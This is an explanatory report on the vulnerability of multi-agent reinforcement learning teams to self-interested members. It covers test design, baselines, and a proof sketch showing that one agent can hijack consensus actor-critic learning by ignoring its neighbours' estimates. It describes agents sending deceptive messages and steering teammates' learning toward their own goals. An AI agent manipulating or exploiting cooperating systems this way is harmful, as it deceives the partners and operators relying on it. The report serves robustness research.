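# Vulnerability of learned multi-agent control to self-interested agents

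## What a learned team controller is and how one agent can depart from it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training several decision-making programs, called agents, to act in one environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. If engineers design the scoring so that the agents work toward a shared goal, training produces a learned team controller. This is a set of decision rules, one per agent, that together run a system such as a warehouse fleet, a city's traffic signals or part of a power grid.

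Most of these methods assume that every agent serves the common goal. That assumption is reasonable when one company owns all the robots and runs the same software on each, but much less so when the agents belong to different owners, since any owner may have reasons to change the software on its own machine. How badly the other agents then fare depends on what they were maximizing, what information they act on, and whether they are still learning.

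### Learning with a single agent

The state describes the environment at one moment. An agent observes the state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In large problems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. Often the agent sees only part of the state, so its policy uses the history of its observations instead.

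An action that pays well now may lead somewhere bad. The agent therefore maximizes its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One can read it as the weight the agent gives to the future, or as the chance that the process continues for another step. When $\gamma$ is below 1, it keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite. For example, a steady reward of 6 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$ adds up to $6/(1-0.9) = 60$.

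The discount factor is part of the goal, and changing it can change the best behaviour. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that can return to base down a steep slope, with an even chance of being destroyed, or by a longer and safer path. The best policy takes the long path when $\gamma = 0.95$ and the slope when $\gamma = 0.5$, even though the terrain and the rewards are the same.

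### The team objective and the private one

When several agents act at once, the next state and each agent's reward depend on all of their actions. Two common methods for making such a group cooperate give an agent different opportunities to depart from the team controller.

A designer can give every agent the same reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines a problem as cooperative when the agents share a reward, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the same definition. In a foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, robots collect items from a grid, and some items need several robots. A designer can give every robot +1 whenever any robot collects something, or reward only the robots that took part. Under the second scheme, each robot has a reason to reach an item before the others, even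 though it sometimes needs their help.

The other way is to give each agent a private reward and have all of them maximize the average of those rewards. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses this arrangement. Each agent's own reward gives it a conflicting goal from the start, and it follows the team's goal only because its algorithm is designed to.

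For $N$ agents, with $r^i_{t+1}$ the reward of agent $i$ after step $t$, the team objective is the average of all the agents' discounted returns:

$$J_{\text{team}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i_{t+1}\right]$$

A self-interested agent $j$ maximizes its own return and nothing else:

$$J_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r^j_{t+1}\right]$$

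*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) sets these two objectives against each other. (Zhang and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, which matters for the proofs but hardly for the idea.) Both objectives depend on the policies of all the agents, so agent $j$ can raise $J_j$ by changing what the others do as well as what it does itself.

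A small constructed example shows the two objectives pulling apart. Two irrigation controllers, A and B, share a tank that refills to four units of water every hour. A's valve opens first. B then draws two units, or whatever remains if that is less. On each farm the first two units are worth 3 apiece, a third is worth 1, and a fourth waterlogs the crop and costs 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a steady hourly reward adds up to ten times its size, so A's choice has these consequences:

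| Units A draws each hour | A's return | B's return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The team objective is highest when A takes two units, but A's own return is highest when it takes three. If A switches from two to three, it gains 10 and B loses 30, because the extra unit moves from B's field, where it was worth 3, to A's, where it is worth 1.

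The measured damage depends on which agents are included in the average. The average over both farms falls by 10, while B alone is down by 30. Figura and colleagues average over all agents, including the deviating one. In a follow-up, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) average over only the cooperative agents. This is more useful for judging safety, since the deviator's gain can otherwise hide part of what the others lose. From here on, this report therefore uses "team loss" for the fall in the cooperative agents' return and "private gain" for the rise in the deviating agent's return.

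The conflict also depends on scarcity. If the tank holds five units, A can draw three without leaving B any less, so the two objectives agree. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that learned manipulation likewise emerges when agents draw rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources.

### Actor, critic and the error that drives learning

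Many of the methods at issue are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward. After each step the algorithm compares what the critic predicted with what it would predict now that one more reward is known. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

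A positive error means that the step went better than expected. The critic then raises its estimate for the state, and the actor makes the action it just took more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. A negative error pushes the other way.

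In the tank example, suppose that A and B have settled on drawing two units each and that the critic has correctly learned a value of 60. One hour, A draws three units instead. If A's algorithm uses A's own reward, which is 7, the error is $7 + 0.9 \times 60 - 60 = +1$, and A will draw three units more often. If it uses the team-average reward, which is 5, the error is $5 + 0.9 \times 60 - 60 = -1$, and A will draw three units less often. Changing which reward goes into this formula is enough to turn a cooperative learner into a self-interested one.

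The team-average reward is hard to use when rewards are private, because A does not know what B received. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having agents share estimates. Each agent updates its critic with its own reward and sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours on a communication network. In the consensus step, it replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs. Information about everyone's rewards spreads through the network without anyone disclosing a reward directly, and each actor learns from the resulting estimate of how the team is doing. The scheme relies on agents reporting their parameters honestly.

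### Who trains the agents, and what happens afterwards

Amato sorts methods by whether training and execution are centralized. In centralized training and execution, one controller uses all the agents' information and chooses all their actions. This scales badly because the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so three robots with six actions each already have 216. In centralized training for decentralized execution, the most common arrangement, a trainer uses information from all the agents, typically in a simulator, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. In decentralized training and execution, each agent learns and acts for itself, with or without messages from others.

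When an agent can depart from the team's controller depends largely on how the team is trained. Under centralized training, one trainer sets all the rewards and computes all the updates, so a self-interested agent would normally appear only at deployment, when somebody replaces the policy on one machine. Blumenkamp and Prorok test this case by training a cooperative team, replacing one member with an agent that learns to maximize its own reward, and holding the other agents' parameters fixed. A team whose policies stay fixed while another agent learns against them is a frozen team. Under decentralized training, an agent can depart earlier, because each participant runs its own updates and the others cannot check them directly.

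### Four kinds of departure

Researchers use "adversarial" and "malicious" loosely. Figura and colleagues apply both words to an agent whose stated objective is just $J_j$, and call the same agent "self-interested" in their follow-up paper. Four cases are worth distinguishing, because evidence about one may not apply to another.

A self-interested agent maximizes its own return and gives no weight to the other agents' returns. Harm to the team is a side effect, and Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that such agents need not be adversarial by design. In the tank example, the self-interested agent is the controller that draws three units.

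An adversarial agent tries to harm the team. It would draw four units, leaving B with nothing and itself no better off than under cooperation. Researchers are actively studying this kind of attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, studies attacks made after training that alter what agents observe, in teams trained under safety constraints. It finds that attackers can exploit the cooperative mechanisms meant to keep such a team safe. The attacker in that study aims to make the team less safe, regardless of whether it benefits.

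A faulty agent departs from the team controller unintentionally, for example because its valve sticks, its link drops, or noise corrupts its signal. Faults can do serious damage, but they are not targeted at the team's weak point and do not adapt when the team responds.

The term "Byzantine agent" comes from the theory of distributed computing. In the follow-up, Figura and colleagues define it as an agent that sends arbitrary information, generally different to each neighbour, and follows an arbitrary policy. The definition is useful more for proofs than for describing how anyone behaves. A theorem that bounds the damage from every possible message and policy also bounds it for those from a self-interested agent, an adversary or a broken machine.

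However, the guarantee in the follow-up applies only when each cooperative agent has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours, the network is sufficiently well connected, and the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing. A self-interested agent that keeps adapting to the team could break the last condition. Even when the guarantee applies, the cooperative agents' policy is nearly (locally) optimal only given whatever the Byzantine agents do. B would learn to make the best of the one unit that A leaves, but would still be a unit short. A bound on team loss also doesn't measure private gain, so an operator can't use it to determine whether any agent has a motive to deviate.

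Results from experiments with adversarial agents are harder to apply to self-interested ones. In the tank example, an adversary would cause a team loss of 60, twice what a self-interested controller causes. A perfect adversary does at least as much harm as any other agent with the same powers, so the loss it causes is an upper limit and may greatly overstate the harm from an agent that only wants more water. But real experiments use trained adversaries, and training can fail to find the most damaging behaviour, so a small loss in such an experiment is weak evidence that self-interest is harmless. The two kinds of agent also differ in how likely they are to arise, because an adversary requires someone willing to forgo profit to do damage, while a self-interested agent requires only an owner who wants a better return.

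### Three routes of harm

Agent A can affect B most directly by acting in the shared environment. If A opens its valve further, B gets less. This works whether or not B receives messages or is learning, so no check on communication can stop it. Figura and colleagues note that such actions are difficult to resist in their setting because the agents do not know one another's policies.

An agent can also exploit deployed policies through the messages it sends them. Albrecht and colleagues model a message as an action that other agents can observe but that leaves the state of the environment unchanged, so it can do harm only through how the receivers respond. Suppose B's valve opened first. A could no longer take B's water directly, but it could falsely report that the tank was running low. If B's policy had learned, when reports were truthful, to draw a single unit in a shortage, B would do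 so here and A would still get its third unit. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, the self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages of this general sort without being instructed to deceive.

Finally, an agent can supply information that enters the others' learning. This changes the receivers' policies, so the effect persists after the messages stop. In the consensus scheme the information is critic parameters, and Figura and colleagues proved that one agent can use them to lead a whole network toward its own objective. They distinguish this from ordinary data poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with the training data. Here the information comes from a participant, and the others are supposed to use it.

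An agent can convey such information through its behaviour alone, because other agents learn from what it does. In fictitious play, for example, each player learns by responding to how often the others have made each move in the past. *Attacks on Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, a talk abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, describes how an agent that deviates from this rule can move the game to an equilibrium that suits it better. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, find a related weakness in agents built on sequence models. These agents adapt to a partner within a single episode without changing their parameters, which exposes them to extortion. In the experiments, however, agents that can extort each other learn to cooperate, so openness to influence does not always harm the group.

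### Where the question came from

Zhang and colleagues listed "robustness against malicious attacks" among the advantages of the decentralized method they published in 2018. They reasoned that a central controller, which their method does not use, is costly, creates a communication bottleneck and makes a system easier to attack. But their convergence proof assumed that every agent followed the algorithm. Blumenkamp and Prorok observed in 2020 that existing methods for learning what agents should communicate similarly assumed full cooperation. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued more broadly in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that the field needed research on mixed motives as well as pure common interest, because mixed motives make trust, deception and commitment into problems.

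The 2020 and 2021 studies tested different parts of the assumption, so a team could withstand either test and fail the other. Blumenkamp and Prorok placed a self-interested agent among agents with frozen policies that rely on messages. Figura and colleagues used Zhang's algorithm with all the agents still learning, and had one agent ignore what its neighbours sent.

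## How to set up a test and read its result

To run a test, the tester puts one agent with its own goal among agents that follow the team's method and measures how everyone's returns change. The tester chooses the deviating agent's goal, what it knows, when it acts, whether the others can respond, and the baseline for comparison. These choices can change the measured damage severalfold, even when the team's controller stays the same.

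### Choices to make before training

In a test of self-interest, the deviating agent maximizes its own return, using the rewards and discount factor it had as a team member. For comparison, it helps to also test an agent that fails at random and one that tries to do as much harm as possible, as *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) does for malfunctioning teammates. If the randomly failing agent does as much damage as the self-interested one, the team has a reliability problem, and changing the owners' incentives won't fix it.

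The tester then decides how much the agent knows about the other agents' policies. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an attacker can rarely have complete knowledge of deployed policies, so a test that grants it may overstate the risk. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) favours granting it, because developers usually have access that attackers lack and can use it to find flaws first. Full knowledge is often realistic for a self-interested participant, because anyone who runs the team's software has a copy of one policy, and if all agents share a policy, that copy describes every agent. Knowing the other agents' private rewards doesn't help against a frozen team, whose behaviour no longer depends on them, but it helps predict how a team that is still learning will change.

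The test agent should start to deviate when a real self-interested agent could. This means from the first update if each owner trains its own agent, but only after training, against a frozen team, if one operator trains them all. Freezing the team also makes it easier to search for a deviation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an AI player of Liar's Poker, points out that fixed opponents turn a multi-agent problem into a single-agent one, because the environment no longer shifts as the agent learns.

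Re-adaptation tests whether the team can recover. But a team that retrains against one fixed deviating agent may learn to beat only that agent, so the tester should freeze the team again and train a new deviating agent against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), one defended program for the board game Go never lost to the attacker its developers had prepared it for. After the researchers retrained that attacker against the defended program, the attacker won 92% of games, using only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

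Finally, the tester decides how many agents deviate and whether they collude, meaning that they maximize their combined return rather than their individual returns. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, trained colluding groups against a team of six that shared a resource. A lone free-rider took between 1.13 and 1.60 times its fair share, depending on the setting, while groups of two or three took at most 1.11 times theirs. These figures are per agent, so they don't show that three free-riders do less total harm than one. The tester also can't assume that a team that copes with a disturbance to every agent will cope with a single bad member, because Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the first kind of robustness often doesn't carry over to the second.

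### Training the deviating agent

In a large system, nobody can compute the most profitable deviation exactly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an agent to approximate it, which is now a common approach. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) gives a usable procedure in which the tester fixes the other agents' policies, trains three deviating policies by different methods, and takes the highest earnings among them minus what the agent would have earned by following the team's policy. The result is a lower bound on the possible private gain, because a better-trained agent might gain more.

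Simple scripted agents belong in the test too. In Savcı's game, agents that claim the same unit of a resource waste part of it and split the rest. At the highest level of waste tested, 90%, a trained free-rider took 1.2 times its fair share from Savcı's defended team, and a script that always claimed took 3.9 times. The team responded to free-riding by contesting claims. The trained agent learned to hold back until the last quarter of the episode, when the team had little time left to respond, but the script kept claiming even when contested.

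However, those figures are shares of what was delivered, and contested units are mostly wasted, so the script may have collected less in total. An owner who installs a crude rule and never revisits it could therefore do more damage than one who optimizes carefully. Savcı reports the worse of the two results, which is sensible for judging harm to the team but not motive.

A tester can also script when an agent defects. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with mixed motives, includes agents that defect throughout, from some point in the second half, or only on the final step, and agents that gradually reduce their cooperation over the last fifth. It counts a deviation as exploitative only if the deviating agent gains and its partners lose. The partners in these checks cooperate at a fixed level, so the results describe the payoffs of each environment. To learn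 about a particular controller, a tester would have to run the same scripts against it.

### Team loss, private gain and the baseline

Let $C$ be the set of cooperative agents, $\pi_C$ their policies, and $j$ the remaining member. The cooperative agents' average return is

$$J_C(\pi_C, x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} J_i(\pi_C, x),$$

where $x$ stands for whatever member $j$ does. If $d$ is its deviating policy and $b$ is the baseline, team loss and private gain are

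$$L_b = J_C(\pi_C, b) - J_C(\pi_C, d), \qquad P_b = J_j(\pi_C, d) - J_j(\pi_C, b).$$

Both terms of $L_b$ average over the same agents, even when the baseline is a full team in which $j$ also cooperates. If $j$ deviates during training, the other agents learn different policies, so the baseline needs a separate training run.

Three baselines are useful for judging a team that includes a self-interested agent. Comparing it with the fully cooperative team shows how far the system falls short of what its designers intended, and whether an agent's owner has a motive to replace the team's policy. Comparing it with the team without that agent shows whether the others would do better to exclude it. Comparing it with the same team with that agent's messages blocked shows how much the communication channel adds to the damage.

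The choice of baseline affects how large the gain looks in published results. In one of Blumenkamp and Prorok's tasks, the self-interested agent earned 128% more than it did with its messages blocked, which is the figure they report, but only 55% more than the average member of the fully cooperative team.

The absent-member baseline is easy to forget, but it matters because losing a teammate can hurt a team's performance even when no agent exploits the others. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) tested teams in the video game StarCraft II whose members sometimes crashed and began acting at random. On one map, an ordinary team's win rate fell from 85% to 44% as the crash rate rose from 1% to 10%.

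### A worked example with six robots

The numbers in this example are invented. Six warehouse robots each earn a point for every parcel they deliver. They help one another with heavy parcels and report which aisles are empty. The operator stops training the team, and the owner of the sixth robot then retrains it to maximize its own deliveries. It stops helping, takes parcels that others were about to collect, and reports full aisles as empty.

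| Run | Average return of the other five | Sixth robot's return |
|---|---|---|
| All six cooperate | 100 | 100 |
| Sixth robot absent | 75 | none |
| Sixth robot self-interested, messages blocked | 70 | 120 |
| Sixth robot self-interested, messages on | 60 | 150 |

In the single run in the last row, the five cooperative robots lose 40 points (40%) compared with the fully cooperative team, 15 points (20%) compared with the team without the sixth robot, and 10 points (14%) compared with the run with blocked messages. A vendor and a critic could each quote a correct percentage but give very different impressions by choosing different baselines.

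The same rows split the total loss by route:

$$\underbrace{(100-75)}_{\text{lost help}} + \underbrace{(75-70)}_{\text{competing actions}} + \underbrace{(70-60)}_{\text{false messages}} = 25 + 5 + 10 = 40.$$

So more than half of the loss would have occurred if the sixth robot had broken down. A perfect filter on its messages would recover at most 10 points if the robot's policy stayed the same. The robot would also still gain by deviating, because it earns 120 with its messages blocked and 100 by cooperating.

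The three parts always add up to the total, but their labels are approximate. An absent robot leaves parcels for the others, so the 25 points understate what its help was worth. The 10 points are the difference between sending false messages and staying silent; the lost help includes the value of the truthful messages the robot used to send. The blocked-message row uses the policy the robot learned with its channel open. A robot trained without a channel would probably compete harder for parcels, so an operator considering closing the channel should train one and measure it separately.

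Some of the 25 points of lost help can be avoided. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disabled one or two randomly chosen units in StarCraft II teams. Win rates fell sharply under most training methods, but much less for teams that had practised with their coordination disrupted. Some of the loss from an absent member therefore comes from its teammates' policies relying too much on it, and retraining can reduce that reliance.

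### What a defended team could achieve at best

Suppose the operator now retrains the five robots with the self-interested one present, and their average rises from 60 to 72. Measured against 100, the defence has recovered 12 of the 40 lost points. This comparison understates how well the defence works, because five robots can't do everything that six could, and no defence can make the sixth one help.

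A fairer benchmark is the goal that Figura and colleagues set for a defended team, the best policy given what the deviating agents do:

$$\pi_C^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_C} J_C(\pi_C, d).$$

If the five robots could average at most 78 against this particular sixth robot, the defence has recovered 12 of a possible 18 points, which is a good result.

The tester has to estimate the 78, for example by training the five several times with full knowledge of which robot deviates and how, and keeping the best outcome. If that training is weak, the estimate will be too low and the defence will look better than it is. The benchmark also takes the deviating robot's behaviour as given. A robot that blocked nearly every aisle would lower the best achievable score, and a defence could reach that score while the warehouse barely functioned. It is safer to report all three scores: 72 achieved, 78 achievable and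 100 under full cooperation.

Savcı uses a more demanding benchmark, a central allocator that always gives the resource to whoever has least. This yields a fair split with no waste, but the allocator makes the decision instead of the agents. A team without such an allocator may fall short of this benchmark however well its agents learn.

### How a test can mislead

A small private gain may only mean that the deviating agent trained badly. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in the game of Go in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. Three of the defenders seemed hard to beat, but the attacker from the last round beat all three. The researchers concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the rest, and that their original attackers had become stuck during training. In Go, one side's win is the other's loss, so the percentages don't carry over to a team with mixed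 motives, but a self-interested agent can get stuck in the same way.

A failed search shows only that a particular method found no exploit within a particular budget. An exploit may still exist, so the tester should report both the method and the budget. The tester can check the search by running it on a team with a known weakness, or on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly. Timbers and colleagues did the latter with small games, and their learned estimates converged to the exact values.

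Testing with too few random seeds can make a result look too high or too low. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting parameters, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues measured this in *CRAX* (2026) for single-agent methods under safety constraints. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval averaged about ±90% of the mean score. It narrowed to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them.

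Yes-or-no results need even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), also a single-agent study, calculates that it takes 93 seeds to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in how often training succeeds. A tester who records only whether an exploit emerged faces a similar requirement.

Running more episodes with the same trained policies doesn't solve this problem. Blumenkamp and Prorok report the spread over 100 episodes, which gives little indication of how a team trained from another seed would perform. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recommend ten independent training runs as a default. They found that a third of 75 papers in the field gave no proper estimate of uncertainty.

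The team and the deviating agent each have their own random seeds. For each trained team, the tester should try several agent seeds, keep the most successful deviating agent, and measure it again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Across team seeds, the tester should report the average result, its uncertainty and the worst case.

Even a precise average can hide one member's very low return. In the warehouse, an average of 60 could mean that all five robots earn 60, or that four earn 75 and one earns nothing. The difference matters a lot if the robots have different owners, so a report should give each member's return, or at least the lowest.

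Measures of fairness, by contrast, don't show how much of the resource is lost. Under one of the methods Savcı tested, every agent claimed the resource at every step, so a free-rider got exactly its fair share. At the highest level of waste, this constant claiming destroyed 90% of the resource even when no free-rider was present.

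## When a team learns by averaging estimates, one agent can set the goal

Zhang and colleagues designed their consensus scheme for groups such as vehicle fleets, sensor networks and power grids. Agents with private rewards average their estimates. Figura and colleagues proved that one agent can replace the team objective with its own by skipping one step of the algorithm. The agent keeps sending its estimates but ignores the ones it receives. It doesn't need to break into another machine or lie about its rewards.

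### How the consensus method works

An agent that serves the team has to know how a change in its own policy would affect the team's average return. For the long-run average reward, Zhang and colleagues proved that the answer for agent $i$ has two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J_{\text{team}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log \pi^i(a^i\mid s)\; A_{\text{team}}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\theta^i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $a$ for the joint action of all agents. The advantage $A_{\text{team}}(s,a)$ measures how much better that joint action is for the team than its usual behaviour in state $s$. Agent $i$ can compute the first factor on its own from its policy, but the advantage depends on every agent's rewards, and agent $i$ observes only its own.

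Each agent therefore keeps two estimates. The function $\hat r(s,a;\lambda^i)$ estimates the reward the team receives on average for joint action $a$ in state $s$, and the critic $V(s;v^i)$ estimates the team's return. All agents observe the state and the joint action and use the same formula or network design, so a parameter has the same meaning for every agent. In the linear case that the proofs cover, $\hat r$ is a sum of fixed features of the state and action, weighted by $\lambda^i$.

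After each step, agent $i$ receives its private reward $r^i$ and nudges both estimates towards it. In the discounted version that Figura and colleagues study, with $s'$ for the next state, this local update is

$$\tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \alpha_t\left[r^i - \hat r(s,a;\lambda^i)\right]\nabla_\lambda \hat r(s,a;\lambda^i)$$

$$\tilde v^i = v^i + \alpha_t\left[r^i + \gamma V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i)\right]\nabla_v V(s;v^i)$$

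The agent then sends $\tilde\lambda^i$ and $\tilde v^i$ to its neighbours and takes the consensus step, in which $c(i,j)$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$'s parameters:

$$\lambda^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j, \qquad v^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde v^j$$

Each agent updates its estimate $\lambda$ of the team's reward using only its own reward. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) points out that this local update is biased when taken alone. Averaging the agents' estimates corrects the bias. Suppose that all the agents currently hold the same $\lambda$. Each moves it by an amount proportional to its own reward minus $\lambda$. The average of those moves is proportional to the average reward minus $\lambda$, which is the move an agent would make if it could see everyone's rewards.

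The policy update uses the averaged estimates. Agent $i$ computes a temporal-difference error with the estimated team reward in the place of its own,

$$\Delta^i = \hat r(s,a;\lambda^i) + \gamma V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i),$$

and uses it in the usual actor update:

$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \beta_t\,\Delta^i\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$$

An agent's own reward therefore enters its policy update only through $\lambda^i$ and $v^i$, after mixing with everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues count this as a privacy benefit, since no agent can work out another's rewards or policy from the shared estimate. It also means that an agent that controls the shared estimate can determine what all the policies learn.

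The averaging weights must meet two conditions. The weights an agent applies to incoming estimates must add up to one, which makes the result an average. The weights that all the agents together apply to any one agent's estimate must also add up to one, at least on average over time, which gives every agent's rewards equal influence. One rule that meets both conditions sets $c(i,j) = 1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$ for neighbours, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours agent $i$ has, and gives each agent's own estimate the remaining weight. Three agents that are all neighbours then use weights of 1/3. An agent can make its incoming weights add up to one on its own, but equal influence requires every agent to apply the rule.

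If they all do, and the estimates are linear, the agents' estimates converge to the values they would reach if all rewards were public. The policies converge to a point near a local optimum of the team objective if the estimates fit well. Zhang and colleagues note that actor-critic learning with general linear estimates has no stronger guarantee, even with a single agent.

### Three agents and one number

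A scalar example shows what happens when one agent stops using the others' estimates. Three agents share one state and one joint action, which gives them rewards of 2, 4 and 12. Each starts with its own reward as its estimate of the team average, then updates it by averaging all three estimates with equal weight. If all three agents do this, their estimates reach the correct average, 6, after one round and stay there.

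Now suppose that agent 3 keeps sending 12 and never averages. The estimates of agents 1 and 2 go from 2 and 4 to 6, then to 8, 9.33, 10.2, and on towards 12. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap. The first round does no harm, because agent 3's estimate is truthful and the others give it the right weight. In the second round, agent 3 should send 6, as the others do, but it sends 12 again. Each further round counts agent 3's reward again, so the rewards of agents 1 and 2, which were counted only once, have less and less influence.

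In the actual algorithm the agents also continue to receive rewards, and these pull each estimate back towards the agent's own experience. Take a constant local step of 0.1, so that an agent moves a tenth of the way towards its own reward before it averages. If agents 1 and 2 have settled at some value $x$, then

$$x = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0.9x + 0.2) + (0.9x + 0.4) + 12\right],$$

which gives $x = 10.5$. In general, they settle at a mixture of agent 3's reward of 12 and their own average reward of 3, in which agent 3 has weight $1/(1+2\alpha)$:

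| Local step $\alpha$ | Agent 3's weight | Where agents 1 and 2 settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 11.8 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 11.98 |
| shrinking to zero | 100% | 12 |

In a fully cooperative team, agent 3's weight would be 33% at any step size. Convergence proofs use shrinking steps because with a constant step, noisy rewards would keep the estimates fluctuating. But the averaging weights don't shrink with the steps, so what an agent learns from its own rewards counts for less and less relative to the estimates it receives from others. Over time, the agent that ignores the others' estimates ends up setting the team's goal alone.

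The same algebra gives a deviating agent in a fully connected team of $N$ a weight of $1/(1+(N-1)\alpha)$. With a constant step of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $N = 101$ agents, the weight is 9%, about nine times an equal share but well short of control. With shrinking steps, the deviating agent's weight is 100% however large the team is. A large team that keeps its step constant is therefore much harder for one agent to control than the theorem alone suggests.

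A wrong estimate matters only if it changes what the agents do. So let the team choose between the joint action above, plan X, and a plan Y that pays 9, 9 and 3:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Team average | Estimate when agent 3 never listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Plan Y | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A fully cooperative team chooses Y. When agent 3 ignores the others' estimates, agents 1 and 2 learn to do their part in X because they estimate that it is better for the team. Their average reward falls from 9 to 3, a team loss of 6, while agent 3's private gain is 9. A constant step of 0.1 doesn't change their choice, since their estimates settle at 10.5 for X and 4 for Y. They would prefer Y only if the local step exceeded 0.75.

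Agent 1 can't detect the problem from the final estimate. It receives 2 from plan X while the agreed team average is 12, but it would see the same thing if agent 3 were cooperating and really earned 30. Agent 1 could learn more from the sequence of messages. After the first round everyone should hold 6, and with a local step of 0.01, agent 3 would need a reward of 606 to justify sending 12 in the second round. The standard algorithm doesn't check for this. The check is also harder on a sparser network, because agent 1 may not know what agent 3 has heard from its other neighbours.

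### The two theorems

Control theorists already knew that in pure averaging, a single agent that skips its updates sets the value the other agents settle on. Figura and colleagues had to show that the same holds when the agents learn from rewards that depend on their policies, which are also changing.

Theorem 1 concerns the estimates while the policies stay fixed. Let $F$ be a table with one row of features for each combination of state and joint action, and let $D$ weight each row by how often that combination occurs. Write $\bar R$ for the list of team-average rewards and $R^j$ for the deviating agent's rewards. In a fully cooperative team, the reward parameters $\lambda$ converge to the solution of the left-hand equation. With agent $j$ not listening, every agent's parameters converge to the solution of the right-hand one:

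$$F^\top D\,(\bar R - F\lambda) = 0 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad F^\top D\,(R^j - F\lambda) = 0$$

Both equations describe the best linear fit to a list of rewards and differ only in which list the team fits. The equation for the critic changes in the same way. The limit does not depend on the cooperative agents' own rewards.

To prove this, Figura and colleagues first show that no agent's parameters grow without bound. They then show that agent $j$'s parameters converge to the best fit to its own rewards, because it never averages and so is an ordinary single learner that treats the others as part of its environment. Finally, they show that the disagreement among the agents vanishes, because averaging keeps shrinking it while the local updates that create new disagreement get smaller. All the agents therefore converge to agent $j$'s estimate, which the others can't influence.

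Theorem 2 allows the policies to change. Each cooperative agent still computes $\Delta^i$ and adjusts its policy as the algorithm prescribes, but its estimates now describe agent $j$'s rewards, so it makes actions that are good for agent $j$ more likely. All the policies, including agent $j$'s, converge to a point near a local optimum of $J_j$.

The deviating agent $j$ gains far more this way than it could by acting alone, because the whole team trains towards joint behaviour that benefits it, including forms of help that the others would never have learned under the team objective. With a frozen team, it could choose only its own behaviour. As Figura and colleagues note, the agent can also train on a reward signal of its choosing instead of its true reward. The team then pursues whatever goal that signal encodes.

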